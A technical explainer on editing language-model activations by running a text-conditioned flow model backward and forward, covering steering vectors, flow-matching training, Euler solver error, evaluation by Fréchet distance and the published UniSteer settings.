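# Editing language-model activations by inverting a flow model: the method, and why solver, step count and guidance matter

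## Activations, steering and flow models

Flow-inversion editing changes what a large language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. It uses a second network, a flow model, trained to turn random noise into the language model's activations. To make an edit, the method takes an activation, runs the flow model backward to turn it partly into noise, then runs the flow model forward with a different text description, such as "Be concise". The result goes back into the language model, which continues from there with its weights unchanged. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present the main published system in *UniSteer* and test it on three language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The method combines two older ideas, steering a language model through its activations and editing an image by running an image generator in reverse.

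### The residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector, so the vector is a running sum of the layers' outputs so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, so a sentence of twenty tokens in a model with sixteen layers produces 320 activations.

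The length of the vector depends on the model. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses two of Meta's Llama models. Activations have 2,048 numbers in the 1-billion-parameter model and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Each activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The points that occur when the model reads ordinary text fill only a small part of the space, and researchers call this part the activation manifold.

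The space these numbers form has structure that people can use, though nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. Shi and colleagues cite earlier studies that found directions in this space for truthfulness, refusal, sentiment, style and task complexity.

### Steering by adding a vector

If a direction goes with a behaviour, then pushing an activation along that direction ought to produce more of the behaviour. Steering in its simplest form does exactly this while the model is running:

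a′ = a + αd

Here a is the activation, d is the steering direction and α is a number that sets the strength. Contrastive activation addition, a widely used method from 2023, finds d by averaging the model's activations on examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average on examples that do not. Steering this way requires one stored vector and one addition per token.

Luo and colleagues observed that the vector added in steering often has to be about as long as the activation itself, or longer, so they set α as a multiple of the average activation length. If αd is as long as a and at right angles to it, the sum is 41 per cent longer than a and points 45 degrees away from it. The result may well lie off the manifold, in a region that activations from real text never reach, and the later layers then have to process an input unlike those they received in training.

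The damage is visible in the model's writing. When Luo and colleagues steered a model towards vocabulary about scientific testing, it fell into a loop around the phrase "the determination of the method". When they steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama towards an "evil" persona with a strength of 2.0, a language-model judge rated its answers 34 out of 100 for fluency. Fluency improved, at the same strength of the intended concept, once they moved the steered activations back towards the natural region. This is better evidence that off-manifold activations cause the damage than poor fluency alone, which could also result from a bad steering direction.

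Shi and colleagues also object that each behaviour needs its own fitted direction, and that these directions can interfere with each other when a user wants several behaviours at once. The formula also moves every activation by the same αd, regardless of where the activation is. Keeping an edit on the manifold requires some knowledge of where the manifold is and which part of it goes with which behaviour. Generative models use examples to learn where data lie.

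### Flow matching

Flow matching trains a generative model by teaching a network how points should move. At the start the points are pure noise, and at the end they should be distributed like the data. Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, gave one of the founding versions under the name rectified flow. For activations, training repeats four steps:

1. Take a real activation a₁ from the language model.
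2. Draw a noise vector a₀ of the same length, each of its numbers coming from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Pick a number t at random between 0 and 1 and mix the two: aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + t·a₁.
4. Show the network aₜ and t, and adjust it so that its output comes closer to a₁ − a₀.

The flow time t marks a position on the straight line from the noise at t = 0 to the activation at t = 1, and is unrelated to the order of tokens in a text. At t = 0.25, the mixture is three parts noise to one part activation. The velocity along the line, a₁ − a₀, is the rate at which aₜ changes as t grows. Some authors, including Luo and colleagues, reverse the direction of time, with the data at 0 and the noise at 1.

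Written as a loss to minimise, with v for the network, E for the average over all draws and ‖·‖ for the length of a vector, the objective is

L = E ‖ v(aₜ, t) − (a₁ − a₀) ‖²

*Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) gives this as the simplest implementation of the method. Shi and colleagues use the same loss but also give the network the layer, the token's position and a condition c, a text describing the activation. The trained function v(a, t, c) is a velocity field, which assigns a velocity to every point a at every flow time t under every description c.

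The network cannot hit its target exactly, and the reason matters for everything that follows. Many different pairs of noise and activation give the same mixture at the same t. Each pair has its own line and its own velocity, and aₜ alone does not reveal which pair it came from. Suppose that two lines pass through a point equally often, one with velocity 3 and the other with velocity −1. A network that answers 3 is right half the time and off by 4 the other half, for a mean squared error of 8. If it answers 1 it is off by 2 every time, and the error is only 4. No other answer does better, because the mean always minimises squared error. In general the best possible prediction is

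v*(x, t) = E[ a₁ − a₀ | aₜ = x ]

which is the average velocity of all training lines through the point x at time t, each weighted by how likely it is.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the network does not have to identify which pair produced a point, because this average velocity carries the whole cloud of points correctly. Liu and colleagues proved the matching result for rectified flow, which is that if points start as noise and follow v*, their distribution at every t equals that of the training mixtures at that t. This holds because the average velocity moves the same amount of probability into and out of each small region as the training lines do. At t = 1, the points therefore have the distribution of real activations.

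The averaging does change the individual paths. Training lines can cross, but paths that follow the velocity field cannot, because the field has only one velocity at any given point and time, and two paths that met there would have to continue together. Where training lines cross, the flow connects their starting points and endpoints differently, and its paths bend. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, gives these crossings as the reason the flow as a whole is not straight even though every training line is. Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, stress that the curvature comes from the true average field and would remain even if the network learned that field perfectly.

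In the introduction to *Velocity Scheduled Flow Matching*, Bondar (2026) calls the flow's trajectories straight, but the paper's error analysis traces the numerical errors to changes in the learned velocity along the path. The velocity would not change along a straight path followed at constant speed.

### Following the flow in both directions

Once the network exists, a point moves through the space according to a differential equation:

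da/dt = v(a, t, c)

Solving the flow equation forward means starting from a noise vector at t = 0 and following the velocities to t = 1, which produces a new activation that fits the description c. Inversion solves the equation backward, tracing the path of a real activation from t = 1 to t = 0. Since paths do not cross, only one path passes through that activation, and it leads back to the one noise vector that would have generated the activation. Liu and colleagues note that their training objective is symmetric between the two directions, since swapping noise and data and flipping the sign of v gives the same problem.

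No computer can follow a curved path exactly through a neural network, so programs take steps. The Euler rule is the simplest way to do it. It looks up the velocity at the current point, moves in a straight line for a short stretch of flow time h, and then looks again:

forward: a(t + h) = a(t) + h · v(a(t), t, c)

backward: a(t − h) = a(t) − h · v(a(t), t, c)

Shi and colleagues use this rule for all their edits. They also strengthen the effect of the description with a multiplier called the guidance scale, which changes the velocity used in the rule but not the rule itself.

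This toy example is derived from the formulas above, not measured on a model. Suppose an activation is a single number instead of thousands, there is no description, and noise and activations both follow the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best velocity at a point x is the average of a₁ − a₀ given x. At t = 0, x is the noise and the activation averages 0, so the velocity is 0 − x = −x. At t = 1, x is the activation and the noise averages 0, so the velocity is x. Halfway, noise and activation have contributed equally to x, so their averages given x are the same and the velocity is 0.

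Now take two forward steps of h = 0.5 from the noise value 2.

- At t = 0 the velocity is −2, and the point moves to 2 + 0.5 · (−2) = 1.
- At t = 0.5 the velocity is 0, and the point stays at 1.

The Euler rule therefore ends at 1. The exact path starts at 2, falls to about 1.41 at the halfway point and returns to 2. Plotted against t, this path is curved, even though every line in the training set was straight. The first Euler step misses the curve because it uses the starting velocity all the way to the halfway point. Four steps of 0.25 end at 1.44, which is closer to 2 but still well short.

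In the same example, a backward step does not undo the forward step from 2 to 1. The velocity at the value 1 at t = 0.5 is 0, so a backward step from there stays at 1 instead of returning to 2. In *SteerFlow*, a paper on image editing, Dao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute inversion error to this mismatch. A step and its reverse use the velocity at opposite ends of the same interval, so they cancel only if the velocity is the same at both ends.

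Liu and colleagues reduce this curvature with reflow, which trains a second flow on pairs of noise and data that the first flow has connected. The lines between those pairs cross less, so the new paths are straighter, and a perfectly straight flow would need only one Euler step. Shi and colleagues train with the plain objective, so their paths keep any curvature that the averaging produces.

### From image editing to activations

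The idea of editing by inversion comes from image generators. Diffusion models, the predecessors of flow models, originally made images by removing noise in many small random steps. Because each step added fresh randomness, there was no single path to retrace. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) removed this randomness in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. They showed that the resulting sampler, DDIM, amounts to Euler steps along a differential equation, so it can also run from an image to noise. They tested this by converting small photographs from a test set to noise and back. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error per value was 0.014 with 10 steps each way and 0.0001 with 500.

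Inverting an image to noise and then regenerating it under the same conditions reconstructs the image, so editing requires a change between the two passes. *DiffusionCLIP* (2021) inverted an image with DDIM and then fine-tuned the generator until its output matched a text prompt. Su, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Diffusion Implicit Bridges for Image-to-Image Translation*, needed no retraining for a new pair of image types. They ran an image to noise with a model of its own type and back with a model of the desired type. A single model that accepts class labels could do both steps, for instance to turn a tiger into a cat. They also proved that translating an image there and back returns the original if the solver makes no error. Shi and colleagues later used the same pattern of a source description on the way to noise and a target description on the way back.

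Inversion-based editing moved from diffusion models to flow models in 2024, when *Semantic Image Inversion and Editing using Rectified Stochastic Differential Equations* (Rout, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied inversion to Flux, a text-to-image flow model whose architecture ruled out many earlier editing techniques. In April 2026, Dao and colleagues described inversion followed by generation under a new prompt as the common approach to editing images with flow models.

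Researchers began applying these image-editing methods to language-model activations in 2026. In February, Luo and colleagues used a flow model trained without text descriptions to repair steered activations. Their technique, borrowed from image editing, mixes fresh noise into the input instead of tracing a path back to noise, as inversion does. In May, Shi and colleagues applied inversion itself to activations, with text as the condition. The mathematics carried over almost unchanged, but the results are harder to check, because a person can see whether an edited photograph still shows the same room but cannot judge a vector of 2,048 numbers by eye. Luo and colleagues had to compare populations of generated and real activations statistically, and the effect of a single edit becomes visible only in the text that the language model then writes.

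## Training a flow model on a language model's activations

The builder of a flow model chooses which activations to collect, how to scale them, how large a network to train and whether to pair each activation with a text description. The two main systems differ on most of these choices because they serve different purposes. Luo and colleagues wanted to model the activations a layer normally produces, so their Generative Latent Prior (GLP) takes no text description. Shi and colleagues wanted the flow to change with a description, so they trained UniSteer on activations that were each paired with a sentence.

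### Collecting activations for GLP

Luo and colleagues trained GLP on activations from FineWeb text, a public collection of web pages used to train language models. They ran one billion tokens of it through each Llama model and recorded the residual stream at the middle layer (layer 7 in the 1-billion-parameter model and layer 15 in the 8-billion-parameter one). They kept the activations at every token position except that of the special token that opens each document.

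A billion activations of 2,048 numbers each would fill about 4 terabytes at two bytes per number. To avoid storing them all, one process runs the language model and fills a fixed-size buffer with activations, while another trains the flow model on them and then clears the buffer. The flow model sees each activation once and trains in batches of 4,096. The longest training run took 5.6 days on a single A100 data-centre graphics processor.

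GLP models each activation without information about the neighbouring tokens. This keeps the network simple, but Luo and colleagues list it as a limitation. Such a model can generate activations that are each plausible alone but do not fit together as one sentence.

### Matching the scale of the noise

The noise in flow matching has mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate (each number in the vector), whereas the coordinates of raw activations can have any mean and variance. Luo and colleagues therefore compute each coordinate's mean m and standard deviation s in advance, and replace every value x with (x − m)/s. For example, if a coordinate has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.2, a value of 3.4 becomes 2. After the flow model produces an activation, they multiply each coordinate by its s and add its m to return the activation to the language model's scale.

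Without standardisation, the noise would be about five and a half times as long as the average activation in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The average activation has a reported length of 11.6, while a noise vector with 4,096 coordinates has a length of about 64, the square root of 4,096. A mixture at t = 0.5 would therefore be mostly noise, and the two parts would be equally long only at about t = 0.85. Standardised activations also have a typical length of about 64, so the two parts are about equally long at t = 0.5.

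The training loss adds up squared errors, so a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 can contribute a hundred times as much as one with a standard deviation of 1. Without standardising, training would concentrate on the coordinates with the largest spread, whether or not they affect the text. The flow model still has to learn the relations between coordinates, which standardising does not remove.

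### Making the network wide enough

GLP is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of simple layers that each transform one vector. The network uses the flow time t to scale signals inside each block. Its width, the number of values it carries from block to block, is twice the length of the activation, which makes it 4,096 for the smaller Llama. Luo and colleagues found in early experiments that sufficient width was critical for the quality of the generated activations.

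The network's width matters even though real activations fill only a small part of the space. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, for flow models trained on the outputs of image encoders. Noise points in all directions, so the mixtures of noise and data spread over the whole space even if the data do not. The target velocity a₁ − a₀ also contains the noise, so the network has to carry all of the noise's coordinates from input to output. They proved that if the width d is smaller than the vector length n, the loss cannot fall below the variance of the target in its n − d least variable directions. The proof covers networks in which everything passes through the narrow part.

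They checked this by training networks on a single image, which any adequate model should memorise. All the variance then comes from the noise, and the lowest possible loss per coordinate is (n − d)/n, where n is the vector length and d is the network's width. With a width of 384 and vectors of 768 numbers, this bound is 0.5, and the measured loss was 0.52. With a width of 768 and vectors of 1,024 numbers, the bound is 0.25, and the loss was 0.27. The loss dropped to about 0.02 when the width equalled the vector length. Doubling the depth of a narrow network from 12 to 24 layers did not reduce the loss.

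A network wider than its vectors avoids this barrier but may still fit poorly. *Information Is Not Implementation* (2026) points to image models in which a network of width 1,536, with vectors of 768 or 1,024 numbers, still did better when it predicted the clean data instead of the velocity.

### Attaching descriptions in UniSteer

UniSteer needs pairs of activations and descriptions, and web pages do not come with descriptions. Shi and colleagues built about 270,000 training examples from existing datasets whose texts already had labels:

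- For behaviours, they used Persona Vectors, which covers traits such as evil and sycophancy, and HH-RLHF and HelpSteer, which contain human judgements of answers.
- For specific concepts, they used Concept500 from the steering benchmark AxBench.
- For explicit requirements, such as including a certain phrase, they used the training parts of RECAST-5 and RECAST-10.

Short templates turn the labels into sentences, such as "Be evil." If a text has several labels, the template merges them into one sentence. The researchers then run the language model on each text and record activations from selected layers at the response tokens.

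Each of the 270,000 examples is a whole text, so the corpus produces many more than 270,000 activations, though probably still far fewer than GLP's. If each response had 200 tokens, the corpus would contain 54 million activations per layer. It is also narrower than GLP's, because Shi and colleagues chose the mixture to cover every family of attributes in their tests. Good test results are therefore only weak evidence that the model can handle new kinds of descriptions.

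The labels are also coarse, because every token is given the description of the whole response. An "evil" answer contains many words that would appear in any answer, and their activations may barely reflect the trait. For those tokens, the flow under "Be evil." should differ little from the flow under another description. The network takes token position as an input, so it can at least learn that some requirements matter mainly at the start or end of a response.

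A separate model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, converts each description into a vector. Its weights stay frozen, and a small trained layer maps the vector to the flow model's width. The flow model's design is based on the diffusion transformer (DiT), a network from image generation.

The network also receives the layer number, so one model can serve several layers, but this may reduce quality. Luo and colleagues also trained GLP on all 16 layers of the smaller Llama. Its samples for the middle layer were further from real activations than those of a model trained on that layer alone, at a distance of 0.66 against 0.55 on the measure defined below. Shi and colleagues edit only the middle layer, so they may be losing quality by using a model that also covers the other layers.

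UniSteer trains for ten passes over its examples, whereas GLP trains for one pass over its activations. Each UniSteer pass draws new noise and new flow times, so the mixtures differ even though the activations repeat. UniSteer's batches are much smaller than GLP's, with 32 examples per update for the Llama model and 64 for the two Qwen models. It uses two GPUs and accumulates gradients over eight steps, with two examples per GPU at each step for Llama and four for Qwen.

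### Dropping the description during training

Shi and colleagues also need a velocity for the case with no description. Training a separate network would supply one, but as *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook-style survey, explains, one network can do both jobs if it has a special null label. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) writes this as one extra step before the usual loss:

c̃ = c with probability 1 − p_drop, and c̃ = ∅ with probability p_drop

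The symbol ∅ stands for the null label. When the random draw removes the description, the network predicts the velocity from only the mixture and its other inputs. It then learns the average velocity over all descriptions, just as it averages over noise vectors it cannot identify. GLP corresponds to p_drop = 1, because it never receives a description.

Without a description, however, GLP models activations typical of web text, while UniSteer models activations typical of a corpus that includes examples of evil and sycophantic answers. During editing, the guidance scale multiplies the difference between the velocities with and without a description, so a larger scale also amplifies errors in either velocity.

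### Checking samples that nobody can look at

Researchers check a flow model by comparing large groups of generated and real activations. The Fréchet distance does this using the average of each group and its covariance, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. If the groups have means m and m′ and covariance matrices S and S′, the distance in its usual form is

FD = ‖m − m′‖² + tr(S + S′ − 2(SS′)^½)

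where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. For single numbers, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Groups with means 0 and 0.3 and standard deviations 1 and 0.8 are 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 apart.

Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated activations with 50,000 real ones. Two finite samples of real activations differ a little by chance, so the researchers measured the distance between two such samples as a floor. They also compared GLP with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders had an easier task because they started from real activations, while GLP started from pure noise.

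The distance grows with the length of the vector, so figures for different language models are not comparable. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) corrects for this by dividing each distance by its floor. The last column below shows GLP's figures divided in the same way.

| Language model | Source of activations | Fréchet distance | Multiple of floor |
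|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Real activations (floor) | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Llama 1B | GLP, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| Llama 1B | GLP, 0.9 billion parameters | 0.61 | 2.8 |
| Llama 1B | GLP, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.55 | 2.5 |
| Llama 1B | GLP, 3.3 billion parameters | 0.53 | 2.4 |
| Llama 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 1.99 | 9.0 |
| Llama 8B | Real activations (floor) | 2.60 | 1.0 |
| Llama 8B | GLP, 3.4 billion parameters | 5.93 | 2.3 |
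| Llama 8B | Sparse autoencoder | 6.91 | 2.7 |

GLP does much better than the autoencoder on the smaller Llama but only slightly better on the larger one. Its best model for the smaller Llama has about three times as many parameters as the Llama itself. The GLP model's score is still more than twice the floor.

A low Fréchet distance is also limited evidence that samples are realistic, because the formula uses only means and covariances. Points from a single bell curve with the right mean and covariance would score about as well as real activations, even though they would miss any clusters or bends in the manifold. Luo and colleagues also plotted activations along their two directions of greatest variation. GLP's samples looked real in this plot if generation used enough steps. But the autoencoder's reconstructions looked real too, so the plot cannot be used to tell the two methods apart.

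A more direct test uses the language model itself. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token, so a higher loss means worse predictions. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions raises the loss if the reconstructions lack information that the later layers need. Luo and colleagues made GLP's reconstructions by mixing each activation half and half with noise and then removing the noise in 20 steps. They replaced the activations of all ordinary tokens in 2,048 passages of web text that neither GLP nor the autoencoder had been trained on.

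The loss of the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose by 0.0513 with GLP and by 0.1976 with the autoencoder. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, rose by 5 per cent and 22 per cent. On the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, which neither method had trained on, the loss rose by 0.0860 with GLP and by 0.2224 with the autoencoder.

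The two methods face different constraints, since an autoencoder has to express the activation with a few features, while GLP receives all of it with noise added. Luo and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder's reconstructions lie further off the manifold. The result is encouraging for inversion editing because it shows that the denoiser can repair a half-noised activation well enough for the language model to use, but it does not measure the error from converting an activation to noise and back.

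### Compute, data and steering quality

Luo and colleagues trained GLPs of four sizes on the smaller Llama and fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached with each amount of compute:

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^(−0.169)

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of activations processed. The constant 0.52 is the estimated loss of a perfect network, which is above zero because the noise vector in a mixture cannot be determined from the mixture alone. The rest of the loss halves each time compute grows about sixtyfold.

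For the largest GLP, the formula gives a loss of about 0.76. For comparison, the losses of two simpler predictors can be calculated from the training formula. Always predicting zero gives a loss of 2 per coordinate, with 1 from the activation and 1 from the noise. The best linear prediction from each coordinate alone, using its mean and variance, gives π/2, or about 1.57. GLP has therefore learned much more than the spread of each coordinate. But reducing its loss from 0.76 to 0.64 would take sixty times the compute, if the curve continues.

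Steering worked better when the GLP had a lower loss. Luo and colleagues steered the smaller Llama towards positive sentiment, repaired the activations with GLPs from different stages of training, and had a language model score the text for sentiment and fluency. The scores rose with compute, closely tracking the fall in loss. The researchers tested each GLP on only 100 continuations at each steering strength, and averaged only over steering vectors at least as long as a typical activation, where the repair helps most. Inversion editing uses a different procedure from this repair, so it might improve at a different rate.

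Hinjos and Urcelay repeated the recipe on two protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of words. The loss again fell smoothly with compute, but the exponent was 0.056 instead of 0.169. Their runs covered only about a tenfold range of compute, so they treat the exponent as a description of those runs rather than a scaling law.

Their results also weaken the case for judging a flow model by its loss alone. A 3-block network trained on 500 million activations used less compute than a 24-block network trained on 100 million and had a slightly worse loss (0.946 against 0.924), yet its samples were closer to real activations (3.33 times the floor against 4.06). These are single runs on proteins, but they suggest that a wider range of data can improve samples in ways the loss does not reflect. This matters for UniSteer because its training data are much narrower than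 GLP's.

### What the UniSteer paper leaves out

Shi and colleagues do not say whether they standardise activations, and their editing formulas contain no scaling step. An inversion time of 0.5 could therefore mean an even mixture of activation and noise, or mostly noise if the activations are raw and as small in magnitude as the larger Llama's. Copying their inversion times into a model with different scaling may produce much deeper or shallower edits than theirs.

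The paper gives no value for p_drop. If it was very small, the network had little practice at predicting velocities without a description, and strong guidance would amplify the resulting errors. If it was large, the network saw fewer descriptions and may follow them less closely. The paper also omits the network's width and depth, so readers cannot check whether the network is at least as wide as the activations.

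In June 2026, the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had no links to a model, dataset or demonstration that could fill these gaps. Luo and colleagues have released the code for GLP.

The most serious omission is that Shi and colleagues do not check the flow's samples, reporting neither a Fréchet distance nor the rise in the language model's loss. Their steering and classification results show that the flow has learned something useful about the descriptions, but not how closely its output matches real activations. Without a baseline for the flow itself, it is hard to tell whether damage to the edited text comes from a poorly trained flow, an inaccurate inversion or excessive guidance.

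## Making an edit: run the flow back, then forward under a new description

Once a flow model can follow descriptions, it can edit activations without further training. Shi and colleagues edit at a middle layer (index 7 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama and index 14 in both Qwen models).

### The editing loop

The user first chooses two descriptions. The source condition describes the activation as it is, and the target condition describes it as it should become. The user also chooses the inversion time τ, the flow time at which the backward run stops. The procedure has five steps:

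1. Run the language model up to the chosen layer and copy the activation a at the current token.
2. Follow the flow backward from t = 1 to t = τ under the source condition.
3. Follow the flow forward from t = τ to t = 1 under the target condition.
4. Put the result in the place of a, run the remaining layers and pick the next token.
5. Repeat for that token, and continue until the response ends.

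Shi and colleagues call λ = 1 − τ the edit strength. It is the share of the path that the program runs back and regenerates. In the pseudocode below, N is the number of Euler steps that would cover the whole path from noise to activation, ∅ is the null label and w is the guidance scale.

```
edit(a, source, target, layer, position):
    h = 1 / N
    K = λ · N                      # a whole number of steps
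    t = 1
    repeat K times:                # inversion
        a = a − h · v(a, t, source, layer, position)
        t = t − h
    repeat K times:                # regeneration
        v0 = v(a, t, ∅, layer, position)
        v1 = v(a, t, target, layer, position)
        a = a + h · (v0 + w · (v1 − v0))
        t = t + h
    return a

for each token:
    a = language model up to the middle layer
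    a = edit(a, source, target, layer, position)
    next token = remaining layers, starting from a
```

The pseudocode applies guidance only while the flow runs forward. Dao and colleagues do the same when they edit images, so that the inverted image stays close to the data the flow model was trained on.

Each edit also affects later tokens. The layers above the edit pass information from the edited activation to later tokens. The edit can also change the word the model chooses, which becomes part of the text the model reads next. The edit reaches the layers below it only through that word. The model chooses the first word of a response using the activation at the last token of the prompt, so a program that edits only response tokens cannot change that word.

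An edit with K steps each way runs the flow model 3K times per token. Each backward step takes one run, and each forward step takes two, to compute the velocity with and without the description. With 15 steps each way, an edit takes 45 runs per token, or 11,520 for a 256-token response. With one step each way, it takes 3 runs per token.

### Why the same description returns the original

Suppose that both conditions are the same description c, and that there is no guidance. Let F with the subscript 1→τ stand for following the flow exactly from t = 1 to t = τ. Then

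F_τ→1( F_1→τ(a; c); c ) = a

The backward run moves the activation along its path, and the forward run retraces that path because paths do not cross. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* gives the theorem behind this, which requires the velocity to vary smoothly with position and time. The theorem alone guarantees a path only for a limited time, but the path lasts for the whole run if there is also a limit on how sharply the velocity changes with position.

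If the flow is solved exactly, running it back and then forward under the same description returns the original activation. This is true for any smooth velocity field, even that of a model with random weights, so a good reconstruction is evidence that the solver is accurate but not that the model has learned what activations look like.

*UltraEdit* (2026), a paper on image editing, writes the edit in a form that makes the role of the two descriptions explicit. Let D be the gap between the new path and the original path at the same flow time. In the notation used here, D is zero at t = τ and then changes at the rate

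dD/dt = v(aₜ + D, t, target) − v(aₜ, t, source)

If the descriptions are equal and D is zero, the two velocities cancel and D stays at zero. If a program still changes the activation, the two possible causes are solver error and guidance on the forward run. Guidance gives the forward run a different velocity from the backward run, even under the same text.

With different descriptions, an accurate inversion does not guarantee a small or well-targeted edit. Dao and colleagues started from noise that reproduced the source image and found that the edited image could still differ greatly from it. They show that the size of the change is at most

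h · ( ‖V_Δ‖ + (w − 1) · ‖V_CFG‖ )

V_Δ adds up the differences between the target and source velocities over all the steps. V_CFG adds up the differences between the target velocity and the velocity without a description. Neither term shrinks to zero when the solver becomes exact. In a *FlowOpt* (2025) experiment with the image model FLUX, more iterations of the inversion procedure made the reconstructed images steadily more accurate, but the scores of the edited images showed no such trend.

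### An exact edit of a single number

A case with an exact solution shows how the size of an edit depends on τ. Suppose again that an activation is a single number. Activations follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, whose mean is 0 under the source description and 1 under the target description. The results below are derived from formulas, not measured on a language model.

The formulas come from Lin, Lim and Erichson (2026), in *AREX*, a method for generating images in fewer steps. If activations have mean m and standard deviation s, then the mixtures of noise and activation at flow time t have mean tm and standard deviation σₜ, where

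σₜ² = (1 − t)² + t²s²

The exact flow keeps each point the same number of standard deviations from the mean, which determines both halves of the edit. For example, a point one standard deviation above the mean at t = 1 is one standard deviation above it at every earlier time.

- Inversion under the source description, with mean 0, gives a_τ = (σ_τ / s) · a.
- Regeneration under the target description, with mean 1, gives a′ = 1 + (s / σ_τ) · (a_τ − τ).

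Putting the first line into the second gives

a′ = a + 1 − sτ/σ_τ

The edit therefore moves every activation by the same amount, 1 − sτ/σ_τ. The means are 1 apart, so this is also the fraction of the gap that the edit covers. That fraction would be the same for a gap of any size.

For example, with s = 1 and τ = 0.5, σ_τ is about 0.707, and inversion takes an activation of 0.4 to 0.283. Regeneration under the new description subtracts the mixture mean of 0.5, divides by 0.707 and adds 1, which gives 0.693, a shift of 0.293 from the original activation. Regeneration under the source description would instead divide 0.283 by 0.707 and return 0.4.

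The table shows the fraction of the gap that the exact edit covers at different inversion times.

| Inversion time τ | Edit strength λ | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.126 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.081 | 0.241 | 0.577 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.553 | 0.804 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.445 | 0.684 | 0.868 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.757 | 0.876 | 0.950 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

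The size of the edit is far from proportional to the edit strength λ. With s = 1, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the shift about 48 times as large, and covering a tenth of the gap requires λ of about 0.33. When λ is small compared with s, the shift is roughly λ²/(2s²), so doubling λ makes it about four times as large.

Shallow edits do so little because they follow the target description only briefly and only near t = 1, where the description has almost no influence on the velocity. At t = 1 the best velocity equals the activation itself, as in the first toy example. This holds for every description and any distribution of activations. In the example with s = 1, the target and source velocities at the same point differ by 0 at t = 1, by 0.12 at t = 0.9 and by 1 at t = 0.5.

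Euler steps and guidance both change these shifts, and with strong guidance the difference can be large.

### From one number to a whole activation

Real activations have thousands of coordinates that vary together. Lin and colleagues handle this by finding the principal directions of the data, along which the variations are uncorrelated. If the data follow a multidimensional bell curve, the flow then splits into a separate one-number problem for each direction. They also proved that for data of any shape, this solution uses the best linear approximation to the true velocity at each flow time. The example should therefore describe part of what a real flow does, but it leaves out the motion that comes from clusters or bends in the activations.

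If the source and target groups differ only in their means, a full inversion (τ = 0) adds the difference between the means to every activation. This is the same as contrastive activation addition with α = 1, so the flow model has no advantage over a stored vector. It can do better only where the groups also differ in spread or shape. For example, if the standard deviation is 2 in the source group and 1 in the target group, an activation 2 above the source mean ends up 1 above the target mean. A fixed vector can't do this for every activation because it shifts them all by the same amount.

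Even in the simple case, a partial inversion differs from the steering vector, because it covers more of the gap along directions in which activations normally vary less (those with smaller s). At τ = 0.5, the edit covers 80 per cent of the gap along a direction with s = 0.2 but only 11 per cent along one with s = 2. For very shallow edits, the shift along each direction is proportional to the gap divided by the variance. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for telling two groups apart, weights directions in the same way, so a shallow edit concentrates on the differences that best separate the two descriptions.

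A full edit can move activations further on average than the change of description requires. For Gaussian data and standard noise, *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) identifies the full flow with the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into another with the least average squared movement. Each half of the edit is therefore optimal on its own in this case. However, a short calculation with the covariance matrices of the source and target groups shows that the two halves combined are optimal only if the groups share their principal directions.

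### The published settings

Shi and colleagues used different settings for different benchmarks. Persona tests whether steering can make answers evil, hallucinating or sycophantic. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test whether a model's answers are true and informative. AxBench tests whether the model can bring a given concept into its response to an unrelated instruction. RECAST-5 and RECAST-10 give the model up to five or ten requirements at once.

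| Benchmark | Total steps | Inversion steps | τ | Range of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 30 | 15 | 0.5 | 8 to 30 |
| TruthfulQA | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 to 25 |
| AxBench | 50 | 30 | 0.4 | 50 to 70 |
| RECAST-5 and RECAST-10 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 5 to 30 |

The total is the number of steps that would cover the whole path from t = 0 to t = 1, and the inversion steps are the ones the program runs backward. A Persona edit takes 15 steps of size 1/30 back to τ = 0.5, then covers the same distance forward. A RECAST edit takes one step of 0.1 back and one step forward.

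Shi and colleagues use the same step counts and τ for all three language models, but they give search ranges for w, some of which depend on the model. On TruthfulQA, they tried values from 5 to 25 for Llama, from 5 to 20 for the smaller Qwen, and only 7, 10 and 13 for the larger Qwen. Anyone repeating an experiment therefore still has to search for w.

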